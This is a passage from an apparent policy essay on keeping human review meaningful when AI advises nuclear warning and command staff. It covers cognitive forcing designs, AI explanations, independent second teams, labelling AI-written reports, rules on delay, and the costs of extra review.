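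People who doubt themselves may also rely more on the AI. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people solving puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each extra point of confidence in one's own first answer, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. Training that lowers officers' confidence could therefore lead them to pass on more of the AI's influence. Friedman recommends discounting other people's advice as well as one's own judgment, and trainers would have to make clear that this includes advice from software.

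Another of Friedman's findings may be more useful in a warning centre. He asked some officials how likely a statement was to be true, such as that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, and asked others about the opposite statement. The average probabilities for the two versions should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110. People apparently find it easier to imagine why a claim might be true than why it might be false. An officer asked only how likely an attack is may therefore give too high a number. It would be better to ask for the probabilities of an attack, an exercise and a malfunction together.

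Teaching people about AI is another option. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes a week with the first group in a programme that gives mid-career national security staff hands-on technical knowledge. Such knowledge may help them ask better questions, but at West Point people's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for understanding a particular system. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 Max, to which Boeing added flight-control software without adequately explaining it to pilots. When the software failed, pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and two crashes killed 346 people. An officer who qualified on last year's warning software may likewise not know how the new version fails, so a command would need to requalify its staff after major updates. Burga's simulated crisis suggests that staff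 should experience a failure during this training.

### What people see, and when they see it

An interface can make officers think before they read the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Gajos and colleagues, 2021) tested three versions of cognitive forcing, which interrupts the habit of accepting a recommendation. A common version makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The 199 participants relied less on wrong advice with the forcing designs than with simple explanations. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others.

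In the earlier example, an analyst who would have estimated a 10 percent chance of a launch saw the AI's estimate of 60 percent and reported 35 percent. The software could have required the analyst to enter an estimate before it displayed its own. A commander who saw all three numbers would then know that the AI had added 25 points to the analyst's estimate. The record would help later readers even if the AI still swayed the analyst, and a command that kept such records could measure how much its software changes people's estimates.

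Evidence is mixed on whether people are better protected from AI influence when they commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large study by Green and Chen in which answering first improved the joint performance of people and AI, but concludes that the overall effect of the order is unclear. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. The West Point cadets also answered first, and some still switched to the AI's wrong answer.

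Forcing designs can also make people reject good advice. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), these designs reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective designs frustrating, and that too much interruption can reduce performance. An officer who has to enter a probability for every routine alert may soon type the same number each time.

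Showing the model's uncertainty is less disruptive. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on housing estimates in which a displayed confidence score helped people match their trust to the model's accuracy. A reliable score would be hard to produce for a nuclear warning system because nobody has a set of real attacks to check it against. A plain count might mislead people less, such as "400 past alerts had this score, and none was an attack" (an invented figure).

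Numbers can also make a guess look rigorous. Pogrebna and Paul report that participants in their nuclear workshop thought graphs, sliders and confidence intervals made AI output seem credible, even when nobody could see the reasoning behind it.

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes a design that comes closer to helping people spot bad advice by estimating how likely the person and the AI each are to be right in a given case. Three ways of using these estimates reduced excessive trust without making people trust the AI too little. But the method needs a record of how both have done on similar cases, which is hard to get for nuclear attacks. One participant also reported deciding immediately whenever the AI agreed with them. An officer who did that would not check for a mistake that both had made.

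Explanations of AI advice have a weak record of improving human review. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which they made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people making loan decisions gave an average trust rating of 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones, and novices were the most easily influenced. Across 16 experimental conditions with explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern of improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

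An explanation can even displace what the human knows, as *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found. In that study, a model condensed its reasoning into a first-person story in which it seemed to work out the problem as it went along. If a warning officer reads such a story and forgets about an exercise that week, the explanation has removed the main advantage of having a person there.

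Some explanations do help. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced excessive reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone. A link from an alert to the raw radar track could meet that condition, but three fluent paragraphs on why the track looks hostile probably wouldn't. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that even forcing designs usually explain only the machine's own decision, and proposes software that helps people weigh several hypotheses instead. For the missile brigade, such software would show the evidence for an exercise next to the evidence for a launch, which would also counter the bias Friedman found.

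### A second team and labelled reports

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that AI's military effects depend more on organisations than on what any one model can do. For example, an organisation can have a second team assess the same question without the AI product.

The best evidence on this idea comes from Berger and colleagues, who compared ordinary AI advice with a method in which a person and an AI system decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people AI advice.

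However, the method did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong. People who received wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time, but the tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 percent of the time. People apparently often make mistakes on the same cases as software. The method did better overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time, but a nuclear command may care most about the rare cases in which the AI is wrong.

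A second team should therefore have more power than a vote. If it disagrees, the command could hold the claim until somebody has checked it. The team also needs evidence that was not shaped by the machine. Working from that evidence would also keep analysts in practice. Kahn and colleagues describe a concern after the crash of Air France Flight 447 that automation had eroded pilots' flying skills. Analysts who always start from an AI draft could lose their skills in the same way.

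Disclosure of AI use is the most direct remedy for added authority. If every report states which parts a machine wrote, a signature no longer hides the machine's role, although it can still suggest that someone checked the claim. Disclosure may do little to reduce transmission. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labeled as AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice.

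With a more detailed label, the next reader would know what to check. If the report on the Chinese ship had been labeled "AI-written summary, and no analyst has compared it with the full manifest", commanders might have asked for that comparison before any aircraft took off. An agency could also use labels to find every report that relied on a model it later discovered to be faulty. The label has to stay attached when editors shorten the text, and software could enforce this more reliably than a busy editor.

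### Rules about deference and delay

Kahn and colleagues compare two similar American air-defence systems with opposite rules. In 2002, the year before the Patriot shootdowns in the Iraq war, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics thought its training relied too much on rote drills.

The Navy gives its Aegis crews a larger role. Several sailors help identify each radar track even when the system could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. But the same manual, written three years after the Vincennes shot down an airliner, told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it had not responded correctly. Rules that teach people to doubt a machine can still lead them to shoot, so nuclear rules have to state what staff should do when in doubt, as well as avoid any instruction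 to trust the system.

Neither approach prevented fatal mistakes, and there are too few incidents to compare their error rates. Kahn and colleagues don't declare either one better, but they recommend that organisations review their rules regularly and update them as the technology changes.

People in doubt may also need permission to slow things down. Pogrebna and Paul's participants thought that leaders might fear a reputation for hesitating in the face of danger, and that objecting becomes socially costly once a group has reached a provisional view. Formal authority to delay would protect the person who objects. Let p be the chance that a warning is real and q the chance that a delay would expose a false one. Waiting is worthwhile if

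(1 − p) × q × (harm of acting on a false warning) > p × (harm caused by waiting)

If nobody has anything new to consult, q is zero and the delay achieves nothing. The harm on the right is smaller for a country whose submarines could retaliate later and larger for one that expects to lose its weapons in the first strike.

Pogrebna and Paul's workshop also tried a shorter interruption. Groups played the same simulated nuclear crisis three times, first without disruptive technologies, then with deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. In the third round, software also flagged points where bias might enter before the group discussed its choice. The workshop report includes no measurement of the software's effect, and because every group played the rounds in the same order, any improvement could have come from practice. Participants noticed that people embraced AI output that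 agreed with them and dismissed output that didn't. If that is typical, groups most need these warnings when the AI output supports their existing view.

### What extra review costs

Every check takes time. A second team could spend a day checking an intelligence report about a missile brigade, but if missiles were in the air, a five-minute check could use up half the time the president has to decide.

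Reviewers can also stop correct warnings. As an invented example, suppose three reviewers work independently, and each recognises 90 percent of real attacks but mistakes 10 percent of false alarms for attacks.

| Rule for passing on a warning | Real attacks reported | False alarms passed on |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 10% |
| At least two of the three agree | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three agree | 72.9% | 0.1% |

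Requiring all three to agree stops nearly every false alarm but also blocks more than a quarter of real warnings. Missing that many real warnings might be acceptable when deciding whether to launch, if the country can retaliate later, but not when deciding whether to move the president to safety. Requiring only two of the three to agree reduces both kinds of error compared with a single reviewer, but only because the example assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that real reviewers would do worse.

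Reviews can also become formalities. Kahn and colleagues describe Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023, which used a software update to add alerts meant to keep drivers attentive. Drivers could easily ignore the instructions, and within months the US road-safety regulator was investigating whether the update was adequate. Similarly, a duty officer who clicks through a reminder on every harmless alert may also click through it on a serious one.

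Somebody outside the system has to examine all of it, because checking individual warnings will not reveal this kind of decay. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how its nuclear systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It argues that AI may have undermined assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave as designed and that governments can test them adequately.

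Finding reviewers could be difficult. The Nuclear Threat Initiative believes that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. The software could also change before the review is over, though Perry World House thinks people overstate this problem because militaries absorb new technology much more slowly than companies develop it. A fail-safe review can also become a formality if the reviewers only confirm that a human holds each post.

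### What each side would accept

Neither side has published a standard for adequate human review, but their arguments imply different ones. Defenders of human judgment would probably accept a trained officer who forms a view before seeing the machine's assessment, can consult a separate sensor and is allowed to hold back a doubtful warning. Kahn would add thorough testing of the system and its users, but her F/A-18 example shows that she would not want a person to intervene at every step.

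Green's standard for civilian agencies, applied to a nuclear command, would require the command to show, before adopting the software, that its own staff catch the software's errors. Critics worried about laundering would also want the label identifying advice as machine-generated to reach the president. The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers questions about human control insufficient, so even a very good final reviewer would not satisfy it without an examination of everything that feeds into the decision.

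Both those who trust human review and those who doubt it could learn from a test in which a command plants false AI warnings among real ones and counts how many get through. If staff stop all of n false warnings, the 95 percent upper limit on their failure rate is roughly 3/n. With 30 false warnings, that limit is about 10 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300. The test would also need to check that staff accept true warnings, or a staff that rejected everything would pass.

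Such a test would have to run on separate equipment, because the false alarm of November 1979 began with a training tape in an operational computer. But officers who know they are in a drill may check more carefully than they normally would.
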